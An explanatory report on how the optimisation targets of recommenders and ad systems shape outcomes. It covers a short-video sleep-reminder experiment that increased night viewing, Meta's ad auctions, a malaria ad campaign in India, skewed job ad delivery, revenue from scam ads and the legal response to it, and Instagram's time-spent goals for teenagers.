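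After a while she may realise that the third feed leaves her worse off and delete the app, and her views would fall from 24 to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement can climb steadily in this way until users suddenly quit "cold turkey". But in their model, views and value rise together if the platform adds good posts. Judging a rise in views therefore requires knowing why it happened, which the number of views doesn't show.

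Measuring retention would expose the third feed but not the second. The tempting feed still leaves the user 1 point better off than staying away, so she has a reason to keep coming back, even though a better feed could give her 28.

### How far to trust what people say

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do more than what they say, with good reason. Answers may not predict behaviour, and people may tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. For example, someone may say they want fewer political quarrels because it sounds respectable, but still seek them out.

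Surveys can therefore also rank posts in the wrong order. Suppose 60 out of 100 readers are glad, on reflection, that they saw a piece of celebrity gossip, but 20 of those are too embarrassed to say so. Only 35 are glad they saw an explanation of pension reform, but a sense of duty leads another 15 to say they are. The survey puts pensions ahead by 50 to 40, although more readers valued the gossip. Ranking by these answers would give people a feed they approve of but don't much enjoy.

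A wish to sound respectable could explain part of what Milli and colleagues found, since the gap between engagement and stated preference was clearest for politics, where people have the most reason to seem reasonable. But it doesn't fit the rest of their results very well. Participants turned down hostile tweets that attacked their own side and kept those that attacked the other, whereas people who only wanted to appear civil would have turned down both. They may have considered attacks on the other side respectable, but they were not hiding their partisanship.

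Whether people keep using a platform offers another check on their survey answers. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts on seven major platforms, who agreed that using surveys about individual posts in the ranking can improve retention. If the answers reflected only good manners, ranking by them should drive people away. The experts' finding suggests that the answers contain information about what people want that clicks and replies leave out. It doesn't show that they measure value accurately, since a feed worth 1 point can retain its users as well as one worth 28.

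## A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

YouTube, Facebook and X each changed what their ranking rewards. In the spring of 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms instead tried to change people's behaviour without changing its target. It had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep, and made these videos more likely to appear in some users' feeds between 1 and 5 a.m. Those users then spent more time on the app at night than other users did, and some of the difference remained eight weeks after the campaign ended.

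Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, argue that the recommender inferred new tastes from how people reacted to the reminders. Their experiment is strong evidence that the campaign backfired, but the evidence for their explanation is weaker.

### The experiment

The platform has over 400 million daily users. A typical user receives about 400 videos a day, watches 120 of them for at least five seconds, and spends 1.8 hours on the app. The platform's ranking rewards viewing time, likes, shares and other actions. The company earns money from advertising, virtual gifts and sales commissions, all of which depend on people using the app.

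The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its registered users to the treatment group and the rest to the control group. When someone in the treatment group opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the software added a small fixed bonus to the score of every sleep reminder. A reminder still had to outrank other videos to appear, and the bonus stopped once the user received one. Luo and colleagues drew 100,000 users from each group, all active on the first day, and followed them through the campaign week and the following eight weeks.

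Luo and colleagues put the size of the change at 0.25% of a day's recommendations, or one video in 400. Because the bonus worked at most once per user, the share over the whole campaign was closer to 0.03%. Only about 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group, who could still come across one through the ordinary ranking.

In the campaign week, the treatment group's night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. The table shows both groups over time using weekly totals, which give slightly lower figures for the campaign week.

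| | Campaign week | 1 week later | 4 weeks later | 8 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night use | +13.8% | +6.9% | +5.0% | +3.6% |
| Total use | +2.1% | +0.9% | +0.9% | No clear effect |

The effect on night use is clearly statistically significant in every week. The later effects on total use are less certain. Luo and colleagues report an effect in six of the weeks, but in three of those it is significant only at the 10% level.

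These figures are averages for the whole treatment group, including the many people who received no reminder. For people who received one because of the campaign, Luo and colleagues estimate that total use rose by 13.5% and night use by 93%. But they calculate these percentages from the average for all users, including the third or so of the sample who never opened the app at night during the campaign. Relative to the average for those who did open it at night, the rise in night use is about 60%.

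The bonus made no detectable difference to people who never opened the app at night, as one would expect if it worked as designed. The treatment lowered night use by about 2% among people who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign, although that result is only marginally significant. The reminder may have worked as intended on a few people who didn't usually stay up.

### How missing data trap a recommender

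*PIE* (Mahajan, Qu and colleagues, 2023), a study of Facebook's video service, gives the example of someone who would enjoy basketball videos but has never received one. The software has no data from which to learn this, so it keeps leaving basketball out. The user therefore has no chance to show an interest in it, and the log contains no evidence of the mistake.

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) studies "greedy" software, which always picks whatever looks best on the evidence so far. Suppose a user would watch 60% of celebrity videos and 40% of cookery videos, and the software starts by trying one of each. There is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that she skips the celebrity video and watches the cookery video. Celebrity videos then have a success rate of zero, while the rate for cookery can never fall to zero because she has already watched one, so the software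 shows her cookery videos for ever.

Real recommenders are less likely to get stuck this way because they also learn from similar users and similar videos. Slivkins and colleagues prove that greedy software can do well if its users are varied enough and their tastes follow a simple pattern. In most of the other settings they examine, it has some chance of getting stuck permanently.

The usual remedy is exploration, which means showing people things they might not like to learn whether they do. For the *KuaiRand* (2022) dataset, Kuaishou inserted randomly chosen videos into ordinary feeds for two weeks without users knowing. Platforms limit exploration because, as *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) notes, recommending content that users are less certain to like often reduces engagement in the short term.

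### From one reminder to a different feed

Luo and colleagues think the sleep campaign worked as "forced exploration". The bonus put a celebrity video in front of people whose feeds had contained too few such videos. Some watched it. The training data recorded only how they responded, not the video's advice to go to bed, so the recommender treated their viewing as a sign of interest. It then showed them more celebrity videos and other entertainment, and learned from their reactions to those too. By the time the bonus ended, their feeds suited them better and they stayed longer.

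The formal model reduces this to a single kind of content. Let θ be the share of celebrity content that would suit a group of users best, and λ the share the platform shows them. Then

match = 1 − (θ − λ)²,

and people watch more when the match is better. The platform doesn't know θ, so it sets λ to its current estimate, m. Reactions move the estimate part of the way towards the truth:

new estimate = m + ω(θ − m),

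where ω lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the reactions are more informative. Retraining and changing a policy have costs, so the platform changes what it shows only if the estimate moves by more than some threshold. Luo and colleagues call the range below the threshold the "inaction zone".

The numbers in this example are invented. The ideal share of celebrity content is 60%, the platform's estimate is 20%, and the threshold for changing the feed is 10 percentage points. A perfect match would produce 100 minutes of viewing. Under the normal feed, reactions carry little information (ω = 0.1), so the estimate moves from 20% to 24% and the feed stays the same. The campaign raises the share to 25% for a week and makes reactions more informative (ω = 0.5), so the estimate moves to 40% and the platform changes the feed.

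| | Celebrity share | Minutes watched |
|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 20% | 84 |
| During the campaign | 25% | 88 |
| After the campaign | 40% | 96 |
| If there had been no campaign | 20% | 84 |

The result depends on the assumption that the platform had underestimated people's taste for celebrities. If it had been showing 80% celebrity content when 60% was ideal, the campaign would have made the match worse and reduced viewing. The result also depends on reactions during the campaign being more informative than usual. The model shows that the explanation is coherent, but finding out whether it is right requires the data.

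### Testing the explanation

The feed was different even after the bonus ended, as expected if the recommender had learned something. In the eight weeks after the campaign, gaming videos took up a 3.9% larger share of the treatment group's recommendations than of the control group's, and anime a 2.5% larger share. The share for books was 2.4% smaller, and for cars 1.8% smaller. These are relative changes, so gaming rose from 3.92% of the feed to about 4.07%. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the experiment tended to gain the most.

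Luo and colleagues argue that this pattern counts against several other explanations. If the reminders had worked only because they were new or briefly drew attention to the app, the effect should have faded quickly and stayed close to the reminders. If people had only formed a stronger habit, they should have repeated their old viewing patterns, but the mix of videos changed.

A more serious rival explanation is that the reminders worked as advertisements for celebrities. To test this, the researchers separated what the platform recommended from how often people watched what it recommended. Advertisements should have increased interest mainly in celebrity videos and similar content, but people became slightly more likely to watch recommended videos in almost every category, and the increase was not clearly larger in categories related to celebrities. The celebrities might instead have made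 people fonder of the app as a whole. In that case, viewing of live streams should also have risen, and it didn't, though Luo and colleagues accept that they can't fully exclude this explanation.

Some of their evidence is less convincing. They divided users into five groups by how much celebrity content the platform had recommended to them before the campaign. The share of celebrity videos rose most in the middle groups, by 1.1% and 1.7%, which they interpret as a sign that the recommender had the most to learn about those users. But the differences between the groups are not statistically significant. The theory could also have fit the largest rise being among users who had received the fewest celebrity videos, because the recommender had the least data about them.

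The categories might also have changed because people stayed up later. The ranking takes the time of day into account, and people may watch more games and anime at 2 a.m. than at noon. Extra night viewing would then change the average feed even if the recommender had learned nothing new about anyone. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would help separate these explanations.

Tiredness could help to explain why the effect lasted, though it wouldn't explain why night use first rose. Petrova (2026), in *Poor sleep and endless video scrolling form a predictable behavioral loop*, reports research in which daytime tiredness made people more vulnerable to losing control over their video viewing. A week of late nights might therefore lead to more late nights without any change in the recommender.

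### Could one video do so much?

The explanation requires one reaction to one short video to have a large effect, when a typical user watches 120 videos a day. Short-video recommenders do respond quickly. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal, 2025) describes an experiment in which an automated browser either spent three seconds on every video or watched for longer when a title fitted a chosen topic. Over 50 recommendations, watching for longer roughly doubled the total relevance score for videos about Russia in general, from 8.1 to 15.9. For the South China Sea dispute, the score rose only from 5.1 to 5.8. But the browser sent the same signal throughout the session, while the sleep campaign guaranteed no more than one extra reminder.

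Pooling the reactions of many users would give the recommender more to learn from, but it would also make the comparison with the control group less clear, because that group's recommendations would improve too. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes an A/B test in which one group's new algorithm led them to watch more recent content. The other group's algorithm was unchanged, but they began to do the same, because both algorithms trained on everyone's reactions. Brennan (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, confirmed this "symbiosis bias" in a large test on a global recommender.

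Luo and colleagues acknowledge that such spillovers would make their estimates too low. They expect the spillovers to be small because only 10% of users were in the treatment group and each person's recommendations depend mainly on that person's own history. But if recommendations do depend mainly on a person's own history, the explanation relies more on a single reaction and its consequences.

Unlike the sleep experiment, the Facebook study by Mahajan and colleagues separated the effect of seeing unfamiliar videos from the effect of training the system on people's reactions to them. In some groups, unfamiliar videos made up about 6% of what users saw. The table shows engagement relative to users who had neither the videos nor the training.

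| Users saw unfamiliar videos | Software trained on the reactions | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | −0.53% |
| No | Yes | +0.28% |
| Yes | Yes | No significant change |

So data from exploration did make the recommender more engaging, as Luo and colleagues' explanation requires. But the gain was small and showing the videos had a drawback, whereas the sleep campaign increased viewing immediately.

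Other systems designed to discover new interests have also had smaller effects. *NEXT* (2026) raised watch time by 0.53% on a platform with about 100 million users. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026) raised it by 0.04% on a Google video platform with billions of users. The sleep campaign raised total use by 2.18% in a group where it gave about one person in six a single extra video. That increase is surprisingly large, and another platform would need to repeat the experiment before anyone could treat it as typical.

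It isn't clear that recommenders usually underestimate unfamiliar content. Wang and colleagues found that videos based on newly inferred interests received 41% fewer impressions than videos based on known interests, but people were 13.6% more likely to watch them once they appeared. This suggests the ranking had undervalued them, although it may instead have let through only the best ones. *From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite problem at the Chinese shopping app Taobao. Its software predicted 15% more clicks than it got on categories a user hadn't recently seen, compared with 4% more on familiar ones. Adding randomly chosen videos from unfamiliar categories produced no significant gain in discovery or viewing.

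The sleep experiment covers one platform and one kind of content, and it can't show whether the effect came from the advice or from the people who delivered it. The reminders came from actors, singers and comedians, some with more than 10 million followers. A plain text card with the same advice might have sent people to bed, or they might have scrolled past it. A group that saw the same celebrities talking about something else would have shown whether the advice made any difference.

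### Would a different target have helped?

The campaign added a well-meant video to the feed but did not change the recommender's optimisation target. If Luo and colleagues are right, the recommender used data from the reminders as it used its other data, to increase viewing and other engagement. Nobody has repeated the campaign with a different target, but some targets would probably have led to much the same result.

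Surveys about individual videos might not have prevented it, because they don't measure regret about the evening as a whole. Optimising for retention might not have prevented it either. Wang and colleagues' system slightly increased the number of active users, and people who watched a video it had suggested came back more often afterwards. A platform aiming for retention would therefore also have had a reason to use the new tastes it discovered.

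Penalising night use in the target would change what the recommender shows. Suppose that at 2 a.m. it can show a user either a gaming video that would keep her on the app for another ten minutes or a quiet one that would keep her for two. A recommender that maximises minutes would pick the gaming video, but one whose score falls with each minute after 1 a.m. would pick the quiet one. Data showing that she likes games would then help it avoid them at that hour.

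Such a target would cost the company revenue, and minutes on the app would still be only a proxy for sleep, because a user who closed it might open another app instead of putting the phone down. A study described by the University of Washington's Foster School of Business linked TikTok adoption to more screen time and less sleep, so the extra night use probably reduced some people's sleep. Luo and colleagues did not measure sleep or well-being, so their experiment can't show by how much.

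Another approach is to limit how the recommender uses its data. In *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), researchers paid users of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, to switch off personalisation for four weeks. Afterwards they used the app less than the control group and reported working or studying more efficiently. A platform could also show sleep reminders but exclude people's reactions to them from the training data, as Mahajan and colleagues did with unfamiliar videos for some of their groups. That would block the most direct way a reminder can make the feed more engaging. It would also test Luo and colleagues' explanation, because if night use still rose by as much, the main cause could not be that the recommender learns from the reminders.

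## Advertising systems that pursue whatever goal the buyer picks

Advertisers choose what the system optimises for whenever they start a campaign, whereas users can't change a recommender's target and researchers seldom get the chance. A shop that advertises on Facebook or Instagram can ask Meta to find people who will see its advertisement, click on it, leave a phone number or buy something. Meta uses the same user data and the same auction for all of these goals.

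### From a goal to an auction

An advertiser chooses an optimisation goal, a bid strategy and a budget, according to Meta's developer guide, *Bidding*. Meta then has to predict who will do what the advertiser wants, which requires a record of people doing it. It can count reactions and clicks itself because they happen inside its apps.

Most purchases happen on the advertiser's own website, so the advertiser has to report them to Meta. It usually does this by adding the Meta Pixel, code that sends Meta a record when a visitor views or buys a product, or by sending sales records from its own servers. Meta matches these records to accounts where it can, then trains a model to predict purchases, much as it trains one to predict likes.

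When someone opens Facebook or Instagram, an auction decides which advertisement appears. Meta says this happens billions of times a day, according to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*. The highest bid doesn't always win, because Meta also considers how likely the person is to respond and how good the advertisement is. Graphed's *What is Facebook Ad Bidding?*, a vendor's guide, gives the rough formula:

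total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for one result, such as a click or a sale. The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a given person is to produce that result. The advertisement with the highest total value wins. Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* explains that its auction also ranks display advertisements by bids, campaign goals and a quality score.

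Suppose a shoe shop has one advertisement that two people, Ana and Ben, might see. Ana reacts to many posts but rarely buys anything online. Meta's models estimate that she has a 4% chance of reacting to the advertisement and a 0.1% chance of buying the shoes, while Ben has a 1% chance of reacting and a 0.5% chance of buying. The shop will pay $0.50 for a reaction or $10 for a sale, and the quality term adds $0.002. For both people, the best rival advertisement has a total value of $0.015.

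| Goal | Total value for Ana | Total value for Ben | Who sees the advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | 0.50 × 0.04 + 0.002 = $0.022 | 0.50 × 0.01 + 0.002 = $0.007 | Ana |
| Purchases | 10 × 0.001 + 0.002 = $0.012 | 10 × 0.005 + 0.002 = $0.052 | Ben |

With higher bids the shop could reach both of them, but Ana would still have the higher value for reactions and Ben for purchases.

Many advertisers let the platform set their bids. By default, Meta bids whatever will produce the most of the advertiser's chosen actions within the budget, according to Jon Loomer, who writes about Facebook advertising. The price of reaching a person therefore matters as much as their interest. If two people are equally likely to react, the budget goes to the one rival advertisers compete for less.

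Advertisers also specify less of the audience than they used to, so the goal they choose has more influence on who sees the advertisement. They once narrowed the audience by age, sex, place and interests, and the auction worked within those limits. In 2025 Meta made its Advantage+ automation the default for new sales, lead and app campaigns, and many of those choices became suggestions that the software can go beyond. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Meta wanted businesses to be able to supply just a product picture and a budget by the end of 2026, and leave the rest to AI.

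### Malaria advertisements in India

A sale is close to what a shop wants, but a health charity may want people to sleep under mosquito nets, and Meta has no record of who does. In 2020 Malaria No More, an international non-profit, ran a campaign in India optimised for engagement. It did very well on that measure. The campaign cost $202,000, reached about 130 million people in 22 states and drew 46 million reactions, at less than half a cent per reaction.

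Engagement also determined which advertisements people saw. Malaria No More started with more than 50 advertisements and moved its budget to those that got the most engagement, which were mainly about using nets and seeking treatment quickly. Advertisements about wearing long sleeves and using insect sprays got less engagement, so they received little money, and the campaign had no detectable effect on either habit.

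Donati, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Facebook Ads Prevent Malaria?*, tested whether the campaign changed what people did. They chose 80 districts in three states, and Malaria No More left a random 40 of them out of the campaign. They later dropped one district because it shared a name with another and they couldn't tell which group it was in. They recruited people through separate advertisements, paid them in phone credit and surveyed them by chatbot. They surveyed one sample of 5,205 people during the campaign and another of 3,052 in the three months afterwards. They also used health facilities' records of malaria cases.

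In their early surveys, the type of house was the best predictor of malaria in a household. People in solid houses, made of materials such as brick or concrete, were 43% less likely to report a recent case than people in houses made wholly or partly of mud, straw or tin. The researchers therefore recruited enough people from each type of housing to compare the two groups.

The table shows the campaign's effects in percentage points. The figures for net use cover only households that owned a net.

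| Outcome | Solid houses | Other houses |
|---|---|---|
| How often the respondent slept under a net | +5.5 | +0.7 |
| Share of the household sleeping under nets | +6.8 | −1.0 |
| Sought help within 24 hours of a fever | +10.7 | −2.3 |
| Someone in the household had malaria | −2.4 | +1.7 |
| Remembered the advertisements | +4.9 | +0.9 |

All the effects are statistically significant in solid houses, and none are in other houses. The 2.4-point fall in reported malaria is a 44% reduction, because 5.5% of comparable households in districts without the campaign had a case. The health records show a similar split, with recorded cases falling by 6.2 per million people a month in urban areas, where most houses are solid, but not clearly changing in rural areas.

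The campaign could have failed in poorer housing because people there didn't see the advertisements or because they saw them and weren't persuaded. Donati and colleagues take the recall figures as a sign that people didn't see the advertisements. But the four-point gap between the two groups is small enough to be chance, so we can't tell from those figures which explanation is right.

In a second experiment, in April 2021, the researchers chose the audience themselves instead of letting the advertising system select people for engagement. They gave Malaria No More a list of a randomly chosen half of the participants, and it showed them the campaign's best-performing advertisements for two weeks. About 90% of the people on the list saw at least one advertisement, and those who did saw 4.9 on average.

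This time the advertisements worked about equally well in both types of housing. In the follow-up survey of 1,542 people, net owners were more likely to have slept under a net the previous night, by 7.6 percentage points in solid houses and 8.1 points in other houses. The share of all participants who said they would seek treatment within a day of a high fever rose by 2.5 points.

So the advertisements could persuade high-risk people who saw them, which makes poor delivery the most likely reason the original campaign failed in their homes. But neither experiment compared engagement with another goal, so the studies don't directly show that choosing engagement caused the failure. People in the second experiment also saw more advertisements in two weeks than the average user had seen in the whole campaign (3.6).

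The revised paper, *Can Facebook Ads Prevent Malaria?* (2026), is more cautious. It reports small, statistically insignificant average effects on behaviour and malaria across all households in the first experiment. It calls the comparison between richer and poorer households post hoc, although the researchers had balanced their sample by housing from the start. It concludes only that the results are "consistent with delivery frictions". The survey samples were also about 90% male and mostly university-educated, so they provide little evidence about Indians who are rarely online.

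An engagement target could miss the people at highest risk partly because they cost more to reach. Columbia Business School, where Donati works, reports that it cost almost twice as much to make sure a poorer or rural person saw an advertisement. The 2024 paper gives a ratio of almost ten, based on the cost of recruiting people for the surveys. Suppose a reaction costs 0.4 cents from people in solid houses and 0.8 cents from everyone else. A budget of $1,000 buys 250,000 reactions from the first group or 125,000 from the second, so a system that maximises reactions spends it all on the first group. Spending it on the second group would prevent more malaria if each reaction there corresponded to more than twice as many avoided cases.

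The researchers had the same problem when recruiting for their surveys, because most respondents lived in solid houses. Facebook doesn't let advertisers select people by housing, so the team gave it a list of people who lived in other kinds of house and used its Lookalike Audience tool to find similar users. This raised the share of respondents who lived in those kinds of house. Meta's data could therefore help find people at higher risk, but an advertiser had to ask for them and pay more to reach them.

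### Who sees a job advertisement

Malaria No More ended up with a richer audience without asking for one. Employers and landlords can likewise end up with an audience skewed by sex or race without asking for it, which may deprive people of a chance to apply for a job or a home.

In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought Facebook advertisements for different jobs and specified the same target audience for all of them. In the most extreme cases, the advertisements reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies.

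The researchers also made some pictures nearly transparent, so that people saw a blank image but software could still read it. Delivery was still skewed. People can't have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have used the content of the images to predict who would respond.

Ad prices can also skew who sees an ad. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) studied an advertisement for careers in science and technology that was meant to reach men and women equally. Fewer women saw it, because competition from other advertisers makes young women more expensive to reach. Donati and colleagues cite this study as a precedent for what they think happened in India.

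Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested whether qualifications explain why job advertisements reach skewed audiences. They paired jobs with similar requirements but different workforces, such as delivering pizzas for Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and delivering groceries for Instacart, whose drivers are mostly women. On Facebook, men made up a larger share of the audience for the Domino's advertisement than for the Instacart one. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn, so advertising these jobs online doesn't have to produce it.

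In June 2022 Meta settled a US Department of Justice case accusing it of discrimination in housing advertisements. Meta agreed to pay a penalty of about $115,000, drop a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and change how it delivers housing advertisements. Its new Variance Reduction System compares the people who have seen an advertisement with the audience eligible to see it, and adjusts the bidding to make the two groups more similar. If half the eligible people are women but 70% of the views so far are by men, the system favours women for the next views. Meta later said it would extend the system to jobs and credit.

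*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), by Imana and colleagues, points out that the new metric introduced by the settlement counts views instead of people. Meta could therefore meet the requirement by showing an advertisement repeatedly to the same few women, or by showing it to fewer men without reaching any more women. In the researchers' tests, the system reduced the skew but raised the cost of reaching each person, so a fixed budget reached fewer people.

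The problem isn't limited to the types of advertising in the settlement. In a 2024 audit, Imana and colleagues found that Meta showed advertisements for for-profit colleges to a larger share of Black users than comparable advertisements for public colleges. Some of the for-profit colleges have a record of leaving students with heavy debts and poor job prospects, so being more likely to see an advertisement isn't always an advantage.

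### When the target works for the buyer

Engagement was a poor proxy for what Malaria No More wanted. A target can also harm other people while giving the buyer exactly what they want. An employer might fill a job cheaply without noticing that few women saw the advertisement. A fraudster who sells fake investments can set the system to find people who will deposit money.

The fraudster's measure remains accurate, so Goodhart's law doesn't describe this case. Better measurement would have helped the malaria campaign, but it makes fraud more efficient. A fraudster who optimises for payments instead of clicks wastes less money on people who click out of curiosity and never pay.

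The auction can also favour fraud over honest business. Suppose a broker earns $50 from each new customer, and a user has a 1% chance of becoming one, so showing her an advertisement is worth $0.50 to the broker. A fraudster takes $2,000 from each victim, and she has a 0.1% chance of falling for the scam, so showing her the fraudulent advertisement is worth $2. The fraudster can therefore outbid the broker, even though she is ten times less likely to respond to the scam.

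The best evidence on the scale of the problem comes from internal Meta documents described in Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* (November 2025). According to Reuters, Meta projected in late 2024 that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. Meta also estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning those with clear signs of fraud, and earned about $7 billion a year from them.

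The documents also describe a feedback loop in which people who click on a scam advertisement are likely to see more of them, because Meta's system treats the click as a sign of interest. This can happen without anyone intending to help fraudsters, if the system can't detect that what interests the person will harm them.

Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance that the advertiser was committing fraud. If those predictions are accurate, about 90 of every 100 advertisers rated at 90% are frauds, so the threshold protects about 10 honest businesses from mistaken bans while letting about 90 frauds continue. Meta was even more lenient with some large customers. It blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and keep running.

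In 2024 Meta began charging suspected fraudsters below the threshold more to win auctions, a policy it called "penalty bids". If the penalty raises the price of a thousand views from $20 to $30, a scam that makes $25 from those views becomes unprofitable and should stop. A scam that makes $60 can continue, and Meta collects an extra $10 from the advertiser. The penalty is therefore least effective against the scams that make the most money. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that tests after the change showed fewer reports of scams and slightly lower advertising revenue, which suggests that the penalty did reduce fraud.

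Meta also limited how much revenue its enforcement could cost. According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers couldn't take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue in the first half of the year, or about $135 million. The limit included revenue lost by mistakenly blocking honest advertisers. Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements that carried "higher legal risk", so the limit was about 4% of that income. Fortune (2025) reported that when staff asked whether Meta would penalise high-spending Chinese partners that ran scams, they were told "No", because of the "high revenue impact".

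Meta disputes much of this account. Stone said the documents "present a selective view", and that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements. He said the true figure was lower but didn't give one, and that the 0.15% limit came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit. According to Stone, user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising content so far in 2025. The documents include plans to reduce the share of revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 6% by the end of 2026.

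Several lawsuits followed. The Consumer Federation of America sued Meta over scam advertisements in April 2026, and California's Santa Clara County sued in May, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta sued over crypto fraud* that three people who said they had lost money to crypto scams filed a class action in September, alleging that Meta had helped to create, place and target the advertisements. In October, Rhode Island became the first state to sue. It alleges that Meta's targeting and optimisation tools helped fraudsters find the people most likely to respond, including older people, according to *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, from the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office. The state's complaint draws on Reuters' reporting, so it isn't fully independent evidence for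 the same claims.

The court dispute is partly about whether Meta only carries other people's advertisements or helps make them work. The Consumer Federation disputes that Meta has "sweeping immunity" under Section 230, the American law that protects platforms from liability for what others post, according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). In another filing, Meta argued that its terms of service don't promise "the impossible task" of keeping users from ever seeing misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026).

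On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act. Its investigation found millions of scam advertisements with billions of views in the European Union, and it said Meta had neither assessed the risk properly nor done enough to reduce it (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million scam advertisements and 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

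The Commission's suggested remedies include verifying advertisers' identities, sharing warnings with banks and making scams easier to report. These would help keep fraudsters out, but they wouldn't change how the auction treats a scam that gets through. A fine might do more to change Meta's incentives. According to Reuters, Meta had expected penalties of up to $1 billion for scam advertisements, far less than it earned from them. The Commission can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, which would be more than $12 billion based on 2025 figures.

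## Instagram and teenagers: time goals, measures of harm and the legal response

The longer people stay on Instagram, the more advertising space its owner, Meta, can auction. Meta's managers once set goals for how long people should stay, and lawsuits over Instagram's effect on teenagers have made some of those goals public. A ranking model can increase that time only by choosing and ordering posts, but managers pursuing the same goal can also add features, send notifications or look for younger users.

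### Goals for time spent

In a 2015 email, Mark Zuckerberg set a goal of increasing the time users spent by 12% in 2016, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations*. Mark Lanier, the lawyer who also questioned YouTube's Cristos Goodrow at the Los Angeles trial, showed jurors the email in February 2026. The Next Web's *The young ones are the best ones* reports that state lawyers at a later trial in Oakland produced a 2016 email in which Instagram's overall goal was described as "teen time spent".

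The states also showed the Oakland court an internal study of children aged roughly 10 to 12, titled "Long Term Retention: The Young Ones Are The Best Ones". Megan O'Neill, a deputy attorney general of California, said Meta had found that the younger children were when they started using the app, the better. Zuckerberg had told the Los Angeles jury that teenagers bring in less than 1% of Meta's advertising revenue. Both statements can be true, because a child who joins at 11 may bring in very little revenue for years but keep using the app well into adulthood.

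Lanier also showed more recent documents with "milestones" for raising the average user's time on Instagram from 40 minutes a day in 2023 to 46 in 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026). That is a 15% rise over three years, or just under 5% a year, well below the 12% in the 2015 email. But six more minutes a day from a billion people would add 100 million hours a day, a tenth of YouTube's old billion-hour goal.

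Zuckerberg had told Congress that he didn't give the Instagram team goals for increasing the time people spend. In court he said that Meta had set such goals earlier, but that he dropped them and the company "focused on utility and value instead". He called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable, and said he assumes people will do more of something if it is useful to them. Lanier asked whether people might also do more of something because they are addicted to it. Zuckerberg said that could be true, but he didn't think it applied here.

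The emails from 2015 and 2016 fit his account, because they predate January 2018, when he gave Facebook's product teams a different goal. The milestones are harder to explain. A company may forecast minutes per user simply to plan its spending on servers. It may also judge a team by whether the number goes up, which makes the milestone a target even if the company calls it something else. The reported testimony doesn't show how Instagram used its milestones.

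Dropping a goal for staff also doesn't remove it from the software. If managers tell a team to increase "value" but the team still compares new versions of the feed by minutes watched and days of use, the versions that keep people longer will go on winning the A/B tests. Zuckerberg disputed that Meta's algorithm is designed simply to maximise engagement. He defended time as a proxy with the same argument YouTube gave in 2012. It has the same weakness, because people can spend as long on a feed that is merely tempting as on one that is useful.

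### Two ways to count harm

Meta usually measures harmful content by its prevalence, the percentage of all content views that are of content that breaks its rules. If reviewers check 10,000 randomly chosen views and find that 5 were of bullying content, the prevalence of bullying is 0.05%.

In 2021 an internal survey asked 13- to 15-year-olds instead what had happened to them on the platform in a single week. The Next Web gives these results:

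| Experience during the week | Share of those asked |
|---|---|
| Witnessed bullying | 27% |
| Compared themselves negatively with others | 21% |
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 13% |
| Saw violent content | 12.8% |
| Saw content about self-harm | 8.4% |

The same week could produce both a prevalence of 0.05%, which sounds negligible, and the figure of 27%, which sounds alarming. Suppose a teenager sees 100 posts a day, or 700 a week, and each has a 0.05% chance of being bullying. The chance that she sees no bullying is 0.9995⁷⁰⁰, or about 70%, so about 30% of teenagers would see at least one bullying post that week. Over four weeks, about 75% would.

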